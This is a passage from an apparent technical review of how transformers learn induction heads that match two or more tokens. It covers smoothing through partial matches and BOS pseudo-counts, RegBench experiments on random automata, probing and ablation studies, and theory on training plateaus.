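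At moderate weights the head is closer to interpolation than to back-off, which is probably an advantage. Goodman reports that back-off methods do badly on continuations seen once or twice, because they use these low counts without the evidence from shorter prefixes. Within a single prompt, nearly all counts for long prefixes are that low.

### Pseudo-counts from the beginning-of-sequence token

Many transformers put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of every text. The matching head can use this token for a simpler kind of smoothing, in which every possible continuation starts with a small constant count.

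In the construction of D'Angelo and colleagues, the BOS token's vector has the entry 1/|V| for each of the |V| tokens in the vocabulary, so attention to it raises all of them equally. Comparing this vector with any prefix gives the same result, and a positional term then sets the BOS score to a constant κ. The prediction becomes

$$\hat{P}(s) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{i\,:\,x_i = s} e^{\text{score}_i}}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{i} e^{\text{score}_i}}$$

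where the sums leave out the BOS token and the positions too early to have a complete prefix. If all the weights β are large and $\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha |V|)$, this turns into

$$\hat{P}(s) = \frac{N(s) + \alpha}{N + \alpha |V|}$$

where N is the number of full matches and N(s) the number of them followed by s. Every token gets α extra counts. With α = 1 and the six tokens and three full matches of the running example, the BOS token gets six times the attention of a single full match, or two thirds of the total. B ends up with one third, the same as in the optimal prediction calculated earlier. As full matches accumulate, the BOS token's share of the attention shrinks.

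Partial matches also work as pseudo-counts. Dividing the mixture formula by $\gamma^k$ makes each full match count as 1 and turns the other terms into additions to those counts. In the example with β = 2, D gets 0.36 of a count even though it never followed A X, and B gets 0.67 on top of its two real counts. These additions depend on the text, so a token that often follows similar prefixes gets more than one that never does. The constant from the BOS token doesn't depend on what followed similar prefixes. Chen and Goodman give the example of "burnish the" and "burnish thou". If neither has occurred, adding a constant makes them equally probable, although "the" is far more common than "thou". In their experiments on news and other text, additive smoothing performed poorly.

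The constant has one advantage, however, which is that it stays the same as the text grows. Partial matches become more numerous at the same rate as full ones, so with fixed weights they keep the same share of the prediction however much evidence there is. A head without a BOS token therefore needs larger weights for longer texts. For chains in which every prefix has its own independent table of next-token probabilities, D'Angelo and colleagues derive a rough formula for the weight that makes the average pseudo-count equal to α. It depends on the number of full matches one would expect in a text of length T, written here as $\bar{N}$:

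$$\bar{N} = \frac{T-k-1}{|V|^k}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt[k]{1 + \alpha |V| / \bar{N}}, \qquad \beta \approx \ln\frac{\rho - 1 + |V|}{\rho - 1}$$

As the number of full matches grows, ρ gets closer to 1 and the weight increases. With five symbols, k = 2 and α = 1, the weight is about 2.0 for a text of 64 tokens and 4.4 for a text of 1,024. The derivation treats all prefixes as equally common and different positions as independent, which the paper calls a coarse approximation.

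BOS tokens probably don't supply pseudo-counts in large language models. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement in which almost 80 per cent of the attention in Meta's Llama 3 405B went to the BOS token. The usual interpretation is that heads attend there when they have nothing to contribute, because their attention has to add up to one. The construction also reads probabilities directly from the head's output, whereas a language model adds that output to scores that later pass through a softmax, and adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the resulting probabilities. Attention to the BOS token still weakens the copying, so it can have a smoothing effect without a uniform pseudo-count.

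### What trained models learned

To test whether training produces these weightings, D'Angelo and colleagues used order-2 Markov chains with five symbols. Each chain needs 25 tables of next-symbol probabilities, one for every pair of symbols. The researchers drew new tables for every sequence, in one of two ways.

Under the independent prior, they drew all 25 tables separately and uniformly at random. One pair then gives no information about another, and adding one to every count is optimal. Under the hierarchical prior, they drew one base distribution, then a distribution for each single symbol that tends to resemble the base, and then a distribution for each pair that tends to resemble that of its newest symbol. Partial matches on the newest symbol are therefore evidence about the pair. The strength of the resemblance was 5 at both levels, so the newest symbol's distribution, if known,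 should be given the weight of five observations.

The researchers compared three kinds of model. In the constructed model, they set the circuit by hand except for the matching weights β, which came either from the formula or from training. The second model had the same simplified two-layer architecture, with no MLPs and a separate block for each head's output, but they trained all of its parameters. The third was a standard two-layer transformer with 64-dimensional vectors, an MLP and layer normalization. Training ran for a million steps, and only the prediction after the last token counted towards the loss. A language model, however, has to predict after every token, so its matching head must work for both short and long texts, and a single set of weights may not allow that.

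On the independent prior without a BOS token, a constructed head with weights of 100 behaved like a plain count and predicted badly on short sequences. With weights from the formula, it came close to the optimal predictor, and so did trained models, which spread attention over partial matches. These matches carry no information about the current pair, but they come from many unrelated tables whose average is nearly uniform, so they can stand in for the constant that the optimal predictor adds. With a BOS token, the trained model attended to full matches and the BOS token instead, and the constructed model came close to the optimum even with weights of 100.

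The result without a BOS token is stronger evidence about the matching head than about training. In the model whose attention patterns the paper shows, the researchers initialized the first layer with ready-made lag-1 and lag-2 heads, which training could then change. The second layer had to learn its comparison without such help.

On the hierarchical prior, all three kinds of model performed about equally well and clearly beat every predictor that adds a fixed constant to the counts. The constructed model did so with only two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, which is the best evidence that the weighting of matches accounts for the result. Consistent with this, the attention maps at sequence lengths of 32 and 128 show that the standard and simplified transformers gave most attention to full matches and some to partial ones, even though a BOS token was available.

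The simplified models learned a larger weight for the newest token, which can greatly change how much attention partial matches get without changing the score of a full match. With $\beta_1 = 3$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, a full match scores 4, as it does when both weights are 2, but a position that matches only the newest token gets 7.4 times the attention of one that matches only the older token. The preference for the newest token fits the hierarchical prior and agrees with Goodman's finding that the most recent word is "by far the most important" in news text. Still, D'Angelo and colleagues do not prove that the learned weights are optimal, and the optimal values are unknown for both priors.

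A fixed constant is also fairly easy to beat when the data have a hierarchy to exploit. The optimal predictor for the hierarchical prior has no simple formula, and the paper does not measure how far the models were from it. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) makes that kind of comparison on different data. In one task, sequences come from order-1 Markov chains with 64 symbols, and the tables for all symbols share an unknown preference for certain symbols. Eight-layer transformers came within about 0.005 bits per token of the optimal predictor after 256 and 1,024 tokens, while two-layer models were further away.

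One of Feder and Urbanke's tests covers the case where a matching head finds no match. When a symbol first appears, a head with k = 1 can only fall back on how common each token has been. In the setting with the most uneven tables, a predictor that used such counts was 0.21 bits worse than the optimum after 64 tokens, but the eight-layer transformer was only 0.01 bits worse. These deeper models must therefore combine evidence from other prefixes better than a single matching head would. Feder and Urbanke measured predictions, not circuits, so how the models do this remains open.

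### Why common words make matching harder

The problem is easier with five symbols than in ordinary text. A sequence of 64 tokens contains each of the 25 pairs two or three times on average, and no symbol is much more common than the others across the training data. Suppose that a chapter of 10,000 tokens ends in "beneath the", that this pair has occurred once before, and that "the" has followed other words 500 times. With both weights at 4, the head gave a full match 95 per cent of the attention in the earlier example. Here it gives the full match about 7 per cent and the 500 partial matches together nearly 70 per cent. Both weights would have to be about 8.4 for the full match to get 90 per cent.

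It would be better to give rare words more weight, because an earlier "beneath" is much stronger evidence than an earlier "the", but a head with one weight per place treats all tokens alike. Training on the Markov chains encourages this, because renaming the symbols leaves the task unchanged. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that an idealised form of gradient descent preserves this symmetry under renaming if the initial weights have it and the lag heads are already in place. The matching head can then learn only whether two tokens are equal, not which tokens they are. Words are not interchangeable in the same way, so a head trained on ordinary text could learn larger weights for rare words, or treat similar words such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" as a partial match.

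## Heads that match two tokens in transformers trained on formal languages

On a Markov chain of order k, counting what followed earlier copies of the last k tokens is close to optimal. Working out how the text was generated gives nearly the same predictions, so we can't tell from good predictions which strategy a transformer uses. For example, Edelman and colleagues trained attention-only transformers with three heads per layer on chains of order 2, and the models reached the optimal predictions, which either strategy could explain.

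Akyürek and colleagues chose a task on which the two strategies differ. They trained transformers on small artificial languages in which the next symbol can depend on something arbitrarily far back, then looked for the method the models had learned. The evidence pointed to counting with k = 2. They introduced the name "n-gram heads" for the attention heads that find the matches.

### Random languages in RegBench

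A finite automaton consists of states and arrows between them, with a symbol on each arrow. To generate a string, one starts in a given state, picks one of its arrows at random, writes down the symbol and moves to the state at the other end. Here is a small automaton that starts in state 1 and gives all the arrows out of a state the same probability:

| State | Possible next symbols |
|---|---|
| 1 | a (leads to state 2), c (leads to state 3) |
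| 2 | b (leads to state 1) |
| 3 | a (leads to state 4), d (leads to state 1) |
| 4 | b (leads to state 3) |

After "a b", the automaton is in state 1 or state 3. In state 1 the next symbol is a or c, and in state 3 it is a or d. The most recent c or d determines the state, and it may be 3 symbols back or 41. A predictor with k = 2 treats all occurrences of "a b" alike, so in the long run it assigns probability one half to a and one quarter each to c and d. A larger k helps only sometimes, because "a b" can repeat any number of times.

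For their benchmark, RegBench, Akyürek and colleagues drew automata at random, with 4 to 12 states and alphabets of 4 to 18 symbols. Each state has one to four outgoing arrows, which carry different symbols, lead to different states and have equal probabilities. A problem consists of 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, with a separator between them. Each string has 1 to 50 symbols, and the average problem has about 382. Test problems come from automata not used in training, so a model has to learn each test language from the strings in the problem.

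The researchers scored predictions in two ways. Accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most probable symbol is one that the automaton allows. Total variation distance compares two whole distributions P and Q over the next symbol s:

$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_s |P(s) - Q(s)|$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no symbol in common. In the example above, the predictor with k = 2 has perfect accuracy after "a b", since a is always allowed, but its distance from the true probabilities is 0.25. The distance is therefore better than the more lenient accuracy measure at detecting a predictor that ignores the state.

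Transformers did better on RegBench than the nine other architectures tested. With 2,500 training problems, a transformer reached an accuracy of 0.926 and an average distance of 0.203 from the true language. Most of the other architectures did worse than a simple n-gram counter unless they had a lot of training data. The architectures differed much less on associative recall, where each key has a single value and matching one token (k = 1) is enough.

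This suggests that longer matching gave transformers their advantage, but the comparison is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Unlike associative recall, RegBench also requires probabilities instead of a single answer. And *MesaNet* (2025) describes a recurrent network that performs as well as transformers on RegBench. Recurrent networks read text one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size.

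### A matching head in layer 5

To see how a transformer solves the task, Akyürek and colleagues plotted the attention of a model with eight layers and one head per layer, trained on 2,500 problems. The heads in layers 2 and 3 are both previous-token heads. In series, they bring two preceding tokens to every position, which is just enough for k = 2.

The head in layer 5 matches the last two tokens. When the text ends in "n h", it attends to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of "n h". An ordinary induction head (k = 1) would attend to the symbols that followed any earlier h.

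The researchers also labelled each symbol in the plot with the automaton's state. If the model had inferred the automaton, one might expect the layer 5 head to attend to symbols generated from the current state, whichever symbols had led to that state. The head did not follow this pattern.

In RegBench the two patterns often overlap. An automaton of average size has 8 states, 11 symbols and about 20 arrows. By a rough calculation, the last two symbols identify its state about three times out of four, so most of the positions that a two-token match selects also belong to the right state. The larger difference is that the match misses most of the positions that belong to that state. About six different two-arrow paths lead to each state, and a head that tracked states could use evidence from all of them. After 100 symbols, a typical state has occurred about 12 times, but a typical pair of symbols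 only about twice.

The attention plot shows the layer 5 head doing this, but only for about 30 symbols of one problem in one model. The paper gives no score for how consistently the head does so across problems.

### What the probes recovered

As Akyürek and colleagues point out, such an attention pattern is compatible with counting but doesn't show that the model represents the counts. They therefore trained probes to read n-gram statistics from the vectors inside each model. Each probe received the vector at one position, the most recent symbols, and a candidate next symbol. It had to predict how many times the candidate had followed those symbols, what share of their occurrences it had followed, or whether it had ever followed them.

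The researchers trained separate probes for each layer and reported the best. For counts and frequencies, they measured relative error, the size of the error divided by the true value. Predicting a frequency of 0.3 when the true value is 0.25 gives a relative error of 0.2.

All architectures encoded the overall frequency of each symbol fairly well. Frequencies after one matching token (k = 1) and after two (k = 2) were much easier to recover from transformers than from the other models, and larger transformers generally did better at k = 2. Probes on transformers were also better at judging whether a continuation had occurred. But transformers had no clear advantage for raw counts.

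The weak result for raw counts is expected because a matching head writes an average over its matches, which preserves how frequently a symbol followed them but not how many matches there were. For example, the average is the same whether a symbol followed 3 of 5 matches or 30 of 50.

Another set of probes took the vectors at two positions in the same problem and predicted whether the automaton had been in the same state at both. Transformers did best here too, which seems at first to support the idea that they infer the automaton after all.

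But the probes cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because a model that only counts n-grams could also produce this result. Two positions in the same state have the same possible next symbols, so their correct predictions are identical. A probe can identify positions in the same state from the similarity of the model's predictions, and those predictions could come from n-gram frequencies.

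### How close the predictions are to counting

The third analysis used total variation distance to compare the model's predictions with those of other predictors, without examining the model's internals. Two of these predictors were n-gram models that back off to shorter prefixes. Another used the Baum–Welch algorithm, which searches for the automaton that makes the text most probable.

Akyürek and colleagues also built a learned reweighting model. It starts from how often each symbol has followed the last two tokens, followed the last token alone, and appeared in the text as a whole. A small neural network, trained on the same problems as the transformers, turns these frequencies into a prediction of the next symbol. The network can learn how to smooth the frequencies, but it gets no other information about the text.

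The table gives average distances over the first 100 symbols of each test problem, for transformers with different numbers of layers.

| Compared with | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-gram model (k = 1) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3-gram model (k = 2) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Learned reweighting (k up to 2) | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Baum–Welch | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
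| True language | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The models with two and four layers are closer to counting with k = 1, while those with eight and twelve are closer to counting with k = 2. The deeper models are closest of all to the reweighting model. Their distance from it is 0.16, which is not much larger than the distance of 0.11 between 12-layer transformers trained with different random seeds.

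When the researchers gave the reweighting model raw counts instead of frequencies, its distance from the 12-layer transformer rose to 0.26. With only a record of which continuations had occurred, the distance was 0.18. Like the probes, this comparison of predictions suggests that transformers use something like frequencies.

No predictor could identify an unknown automaton from the first few symbols, so the transformer's distance of 0.36 from the true language there does not show that it failed to infer the automaton. The other predictors are about as far from the true language over the same symbols, at 0.34 for the reweighting model and 0.38 for both the 3-gram model and Baum–Welch. Over whole problems, the average distance for a transformer trained on the same number of problems is only 0.203.

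The 12-layer transformer is almost twice as far from Baum–Welch as from the reweighting model. This is a better argument against automaton inference, but Baum–Welch is a poor stand-in for an ideal learner. In this setup it fits a model with 144 hidden states, one for each pair of automaton states, to at most 100 symbols. Some facts about RegBench are built in, such as that no state has an arrow to itself, but the probabilities of different automata are not. A transformer can learn these probabilities during training.

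An ideal learner would consider every automaton that could have produced the text and weight each by its probability. No efficient way to calculate its predictions is known, so the paper could not compare the transformers with it. Early in a problem, when many automata are still possible, its predictions might well resemble smoothed n-gram frequencies. It should differ most from an n-gram counter with k = 2 late in a long problem, when the ideal learner would know the automaton but the counter would still fail to distinguish some of the automaton's states. The comparison stops after 100 symbols, so it provides little evidence about that stage.

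The three analyses are consistent with each other. The attention plot shows a mechanism for matching two tokens, the probes recover the frequencies that this mechanism would produce, and those frequencies are enough to approximate the model's predictions. It is harder to establish that the model gets its predictions from this mechanism, because none of the analyses changes anything inside the model.

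### Removing a head

A simple test of this explanation would be to remove the layer 3 head. If that head supplies the second token for matching, the layer 5 head should become an ordinary induction head with k = 1, and the model's predictions should move towards those of the 2-gram model. Akyürek and colleagues did not try this, but Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on a pretrained language model in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*.

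The researchers used texts that repeat several orderings of the same few random tokens. If the orderings include "b c a" and "c b a", c is followed by a in the first and by b in the second. Matching c alone therefore doesn't determine the next token, and the model needs to look further back. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, the researchers found induction heads that learned to attend to the continuation from the right ordering.

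They then set the output of one previous-token head to zero and examined an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right ordering. Other heads must therefore have supplied enough information for ordinary induction, while the zeroed head supplied the earlier context. This closely resembles the predicted effect of removing the layer 3 head in the RegBench model.

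The result is good evidence that heads in series can cause longer matching. The experiment distinguishes k = 1 from longer prefixes but not k = 2 from k = 3 or more, so it does not determine the exact prefix length. It also used a different model and task, so the explanation of the RegBench predictions remains untested in this respect.

### Other languages and pretrained models

Several later studies of related tasks found mixed support for the counting explanation. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained eight-layer transformers on a harder version of RegBench, with up to 20 states and 40 symbols. Accuracy fell as the strings grew from 3 to 9 symbols. They suggest that longer strings require the model to approximate a larger n-gram distribution. But longer strings also reveal more of the automaton's transitions, so a model that inferred the automaton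 would also have more to learn.

Models trained on ordinary text may not do as well as models trained on automata. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) gave language models problems based on random three-state automata. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, did worse than n-gram predictors. In one of the two tasks, the prompt contained 30 symbols and the automaton's output after each of the first 29. So although a transformer trained on RegBench can count matches, a general language model may not use the same method on a short, unfamiliar problem.

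Other researchers have used hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and produces the visible symbols. The automata in RegBench are equivalent to such models. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested which internal representations affect the predictions of Qwen3-1.7B. They altered the model's vectors to encode what a candidate algorithm would have computed from a different text, then checked whether the prediction changed to match.

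In the most revealing case, the hidden states changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, so a good predictor had to combine evidence from many steps. Changing a representation based on only the last symbol (k = 1) had almost no effect, while changing one based on the last four symbols had a strong effect. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use approximations based on a limited number of recent symbols, even where longer memory would improve their predictions.

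This supports the idea that the model uses short-range statistics, but not that it has n-gram heads. The four-symbol predictor gives each symbol its own weights and adds up their contributions, without requiring all four to match. Also, the representation that the researchers altered consisted of the predictor's final scores for each next symbol. Altering these scores changed the model's output, which shows that they are close to what the model uses, but not that the model computed them from four symbols.

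Information that a probe can recover may play no part in a model's prediction. Dai and colleagues could accurately decode the probabilities of the hidden states in the earliest layers, but replacing the vectors there did not change the prediction as expected. In the small model OLMo-2-1B, the same replacement failed even though decoding succeeded. This caution applies to both the n-gram frequencies and the automaton states in the RegBench models.

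Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence for the opposite view in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six language models 20,000-symbol texts from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes on the language models' internal vectors recovered the probability of each hidden state given the text so far, explaining 83 to 99 per cent of the variance at the best layer. In two of the four families of hidden Markov models, the probes recovered more than the correct next-symbol probabilities could explain.

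When Balcells and colleagues changed these vectors in later layers to represent different hidden-state probabilities, the predictions changed accordingly. This shows more than the RegBench probes can, but the next-symbol probabilities are a linear function of the hidden-state probabilities, so changing one also tends to change the other. They acknowledge that this could account for the effect on the predictions.

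They compared the models' accuracy with that of predictors that know the true process but use only the last k symbols. For Qwen3.5-9B, the median k that gave equal accuracy was between 3.4 and 4.7, depending on the family. A model could reach this accuracy by matching a few recent symbols, although the probes suggest that its internal vectors contain more information.

Text length may explain part of the disagreement with Akyürek and colleagues. A text of 20,000 symbols with an alphabet of two or three gives a model far more evidence about the hidden states than the first 100 symbols of a RegBench problem. A model might rely on short matches at first and track states later. Running the RegBench comparison on much longer problems would help test this. Languages with nested structure would be a harder test, because no fixed prefix length can cover their dependencies. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context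 Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such languages, generated by probabilistic context-free grammars, to compare learning from a prompt with learning through further training.

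## How longer matching develops during training

Transformers trained on Markov chains of order k usually learn to use shorter prefixes first. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer, attention-only models on chains of order 1 with two or three symbols. The loss dropped quickly, stayed almost flat for a long time and then dropped again, almost to the optimum. The researchers compared the models' predictions with those of simple strategies. At first the models gave every symbol the same probability. On the plateau they predicted each symbol according to how often it had occurred in the sequence so far, which requires no matching (k = 0). After the second drop they predicted each symbol according to how often it had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol (k = 1).

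Chains of order 2 added a stage. Models with three heads per layer, trained on texts of 200 symbols, went from uniform predictions to k = 0, then k = 1 and finally k = 2, again with long plateaus and sudden drops. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, saw the same pattern with order 3, where the loss levelled off at about the values that counting with k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 would give. (Their "k-gram" includes the predicted token, so it matches k − 1 tokens.)

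### Two layers that depend on each other

A previous-token head and a matching head are of little use without each other. Edelman and colleagues studied how the two develop together in a minimal model without softmax. The model has one weight for each distance that the first layer can look back, and a table of weights that the second layer uses to compare symbols. The distance weights all start out equal, and so do the entries in the table.

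With two symbols, the first step of gradient descent correctly moves the table towards rewarding equal symbols, but it shifts the distance weights towards distance zero, the current symbol. Distance one gets the largest weight only in the second step, once the table has begun to favour equal symbols. If the table changes slowly, the model spends some time with a nearly uniform table and distance weights that favour zero, so it just counts symbols (k = 0).

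The first layer also comes to favor all odd distances, although only a distance of one is needed. In a two-symbol chain that tends to alternate, looking three places back gives the same hint as looking one place back, while looking two back gives the opposite hint. In a chain that tends to repeat symbols, every distance gives the right hint. Odd distances therefore help on average, while the effects of even ones cancel out. Edelman and colleagues also saw this pattern in real transformers, shortly before the second drop in the loss.

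They also prove that two steps of gradient descent can take the minimal model to the k = 1 solution. The proof uses different data for the second step, chosen from the most informative chains, and doesn't cover longer prefixes.

The k = 0 solution seems to delay the k = 1 solution. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains where predicting from symbol frequencies was no better than guessing uniformly, the models learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. It is less clear that a k = 1 solution delays k = 2. Counting symbols requires no previous-token head, so the k = 0 stage builds little that induction can use. But a model at k = 1 already has a previous-token head and a matching head, and a k = 2 circuit needs both. Edelman and colleagues did not run the corresponding experiment for order 2.

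### Why the gradient almost vanishes

Varre and colleagues explain the plateaus for chains of any order. They analyse a simplified transformer with two attention layers, no MLPs, and one first-layer head for each lag. The first-layer heads attend by position alone, and the matching head's attention weights directly give the predicted probabilities. For a chain of order k, they examine the gradient when the model matches only the last j tokens, with j smaller than k.

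The loss is the cross-entropy averaged over all chains and texts. With p(s) for the true probability of token s and $p_\theta(s)$ for the model's prediction, its gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_s \big(p_\theta(s) - p(s)\big)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(s)\right]$$

The gradient weights each prediction error by how strongly the parameters affect that prediction. Suppose k = 2, B follows "A X" 80 per cent of the time and "C X" 20 per cent of the time, and the two pairs are equally common. A model that matches only X gives B a probability of 50 per cent, which is 30 percentage points too low after "A X" and 30 too high after "C X". If every parameter affects both predictions equally, the two errors cancel and the gradient is zero. Gradient descent can use the difference between "A X" and "C X" only if some parameter already affects the two predictions differently.

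The older token affects the prediction only if a first-layer head copies it and the matching head compares it. At the solutions that Varre and colleagues construct, both parts are switched off, so turning on either one alone does not change the prediction. Similarly, the product vw has slope w in v and slope v in w, so both slopes are zero when v = w = 0.

This comparison also suggests why plateaus end suddenly. If v and w start slightly above zero and each grows at a rate proportional to the other, they grow exponentially. They then take as long to go from 0.001 to 0.1 as from 0.1 to 10, and the loss curve would look flat for most of the first period. Varre and colleagues attribute the escape from the plateau to the curvature of the loss or to noise in training, but they do not analyse it.

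The cancellation is exact only in the limit, which is why they call these solutions *near*-stationary. If c is the scale of the attention scores and T the length of the text, the gradient has size

$$\|\nabla L\| = O\!\left(\sqrt{c}\;\, \mathbb{E}\,\|p_j - \hat{P}_j\|^2\right) + O\!\left(T\sqrt{c}\, e^{-c}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the true distribution of the next token given the last j tokens and $\hat{P}_j$ is the estimate from counting. The first term comes from having only a finite text to count in, and the second from attention that is not perfectly sharp. The paper states that the first term shrinks exponentially with T, but the expected squared error of a frequency normally shrinks only like 1/T. If c grows in proportion to T, as the paper assumes, the gradient still vanishes, though only about as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

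The theorem therefore describes places where training would slow down, but it doesn't establish that training reaches them or how long it stays there. It also assumes nearly exact counting, whereas D'Angelo and colleagues showed that the head mixes in partial matches at ordinary attention scales.

The experiments are also some way from these limits. For chains of order 2, Varre and colleagues used five symbols and texts of only 32 tokens, so each of the 25 pairs occurs little more than once per text on average. The stages still appeared, which suggests they don't depend on the idealised conditions.

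### Heads learn the same lag before they divide the work

In that experiment the first layer had two heads. On the first plateau, both spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. On the second, both attended to the previous token. One head then shifted its attention to the token two positions back, and the model changed from k = 1 to k = 2. Ordinary attention-only transformers went through the same stages.

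On the second plateau, the spare head duplicated the lag-1 head, whereas in the main construction it is switched off. Varre and colleagues show that such duplicates can also be near-stationary. The softmax helps keep the head in place, because changing the score of a token that gets almost no attention barely changes the output.

The theory doesn't explain why the model learns to match the newest token first. When every prefix has its own random table, the newest token is no more informative than the one before it, and under certain assumptions a model that matches only the older token is also near-stationary. The newest token probably comes first because matching it takes only one lag head, as the query already contains the current token. Matching only the older token takes two, because the query must contain the token one place back and the keys must contain the token two places back.

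Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied how heads divide up the lags in a simpler setting. All their sequences come from the same Markov chain of order 12, so a model with a single attention layer can learn the chain's probabilities in its weights and doesn't need to match earlier text. The 12 preceding tokens form three groups of four, and each group influences the next token by a different amount.

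After 60 training steps, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. The same pattern appeared when the researchers reversed the order of importance, so a token's influence seems to matter more here than its distance. When all the groups were equally influential, the model learned one group first and then the other two together. As in the experiments of Nichani and colleagues, identical heads never separated, and here they learned only the first group.

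The accompanying proof concerns a regression problem with independent inputs, which the researchers use in place of the Markov chain. It gives conditions under which nearly identical heads first converge on the same pattern and one of them then leaves it. This makes the proof the closest match to the behaviour Varre and colleagues saw, although it omits the matching head.

### Which preceding tokens training selects

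Training may also produce a model that uses only some of the relevant tokens. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) analysed chains in which each token depends on n "parents" among the preceding tokens. If the parents are the last k tokens, n = k.

Their transformer has two attention layers with an MLP between them. The first layer has enough heads to copy each of the M preceding tokens. The MLP has a separate coefficient for every set of up to D lags, which determines how much attention a position gains by matching at all the lags in that set. For M = 3 and D = 2, there are seven sets, including the empty one. The matching head has a single trainable number, which multiplies all the scores.

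Chen and colleagues prove that under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the coefficient of one set outgrows all the others. The winner is the set S with the largest value of

$$\tilde{I}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(Z_S)\left(\sum_s \frac{\mu(s \mid Z_S)^2}{\mu(s)} - 1\right)\right]$$

where $Z_S$ stands for the tokens at the lags in S and μ for long-run probabilities in a given chain. The part in the inner brackets measures how much those tokens reveal about the next one, and is zero if they reveal nothing. The factor $\mu(Z_S)$ is the probability of that particular combination of tokens, so sets whose combinations are rare score lower.

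This factor penalises long prefixes heavily. If all combinations of preceding tokens are equally common and the vocabulary has d tokens, each lag added to S divides the score by d. Adding a second token then raises the score only if it makes the prefix more than d times as informative. That is a modest requirement with two symbols, but with 50,000 tokens almost no second token could meet it unless the first was nearly uninformative. Real text is far from uniform, so this calculation does not predict how language models will behave.

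The penalty comes from the start of training, when the matching head attends almost evenly to all positions and a set of lags affects the loss only as often as its tokens match. Chen and colleagues instead interpret the penalty as a balance between information and the difficulty of finding exact matches in a short text. However, the formula doesn't include the text's length, so the same set would be selected in a longer text, even though the counts for long prefixes would be more reliable. The selected set is guaranteed to equal the true parents if there is only one parent or, in the uniform case, if the MLP may use only sets of the correct size.

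In the proof, the MLP coefficients are trained first, then the first-layer attention, then the matching head's scale. They improve at exponential, polynomial and logarithmic rates respectively. These rates suggest that the same order would emerge if all three parts were trained at once, and further experiments by Chen and colleagues support this.

A more restrictive assumption is that every head strongly prefers its own lag before training starts. With three heads and a window of three, the stated condition requires each head to put about 99 per cent of its attention on that lag. The theorem therefore explains how a model selects lags when the lag heads are nearly in place, but not how those heads arise.

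In a simulation with two symbols, texts of 100 tokens and a next token that depended on the last two, the coefficient for matching both tokens quickly became dominant, without a k = 1 stage. The MLP already had a coefficient for the pair and the heads started on different lags, so two-token matching could develop directly. Varre and colleagues point out that this initialization removes the stages they study.

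### How far the proofs reach

*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves convergence only for k = 1, with most of the model fixed. Training adjusts one number for each distance in the first layer and one number for the sharpness of the matching head, in two separate stages. The proof assumes that the MLP already gives the correct output and leaves out layer normalization during the first stage. Under these conditions, the loss approaches the optimum as the text gets longer.

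An appendix adds a perturbative analysis for chains of any order, using the version of the circuit with two heads in the first layer. Such an analysis usually describes behaviour near a given solution, not the path from a random start. The paper lists the learning dynamics for higher orders as an open problem.

| Work | Model in the proof | Prefix length k | Result | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
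| Edelman and colleagues | Minimal two-layer model without softmax | 1 | Two gradient steps reach the solution | Different data in the second step |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | Two attention layers, most parts fixed | 1 | Training reaches near-optimal loss | MLP already correct |
| Varre and colleagues | Two attention layers, no MLP | Any | Gradient nearly vanishes at shorter-prefix solutions | Very long texts and large weights; no account of the escape |
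| Chen and colleagues | Two attention layers with a special MLP | Any, but may use only some of the k tokens | Training converges to matching on the selected lags | Each head starts on its own lag |

No proof in the table follows an ordinary transformer from a random start through k = 1 to k = 2.

### What kind of data leads to longer matching

Most of the evidence on training data concerns k = 1. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2-style models on English web text and on artificial sequences. They varied how often a token had already occurred in the text (frequency) and how often the same token then followed it again (reliability). Induction heads formed only above a boundary, which the researchers fitted as

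$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

By this formula, if repeats become ten times rarer, they need to be about 2.4 times as reliable. Longer prefixes involve the same trade-off because they are rarer but more specific. But the formula may not apply to them, because a model that already matches one token gains only the additional reliability from matching a second. Aoyama and colleagues did not test for longer matching.

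Longer training texts can speed up or delay the emergence of induction heads. On web text, Aoyama and colleagues found that doubling the context length reduced the number of updates before the heads appeared by about 35 per cent. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads never formed. But in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove that in a simplified two-layer model, the training time before the heads emerge grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. Their task, also limited to k = 1, is to find the label that followed a given item in a list of pairs.

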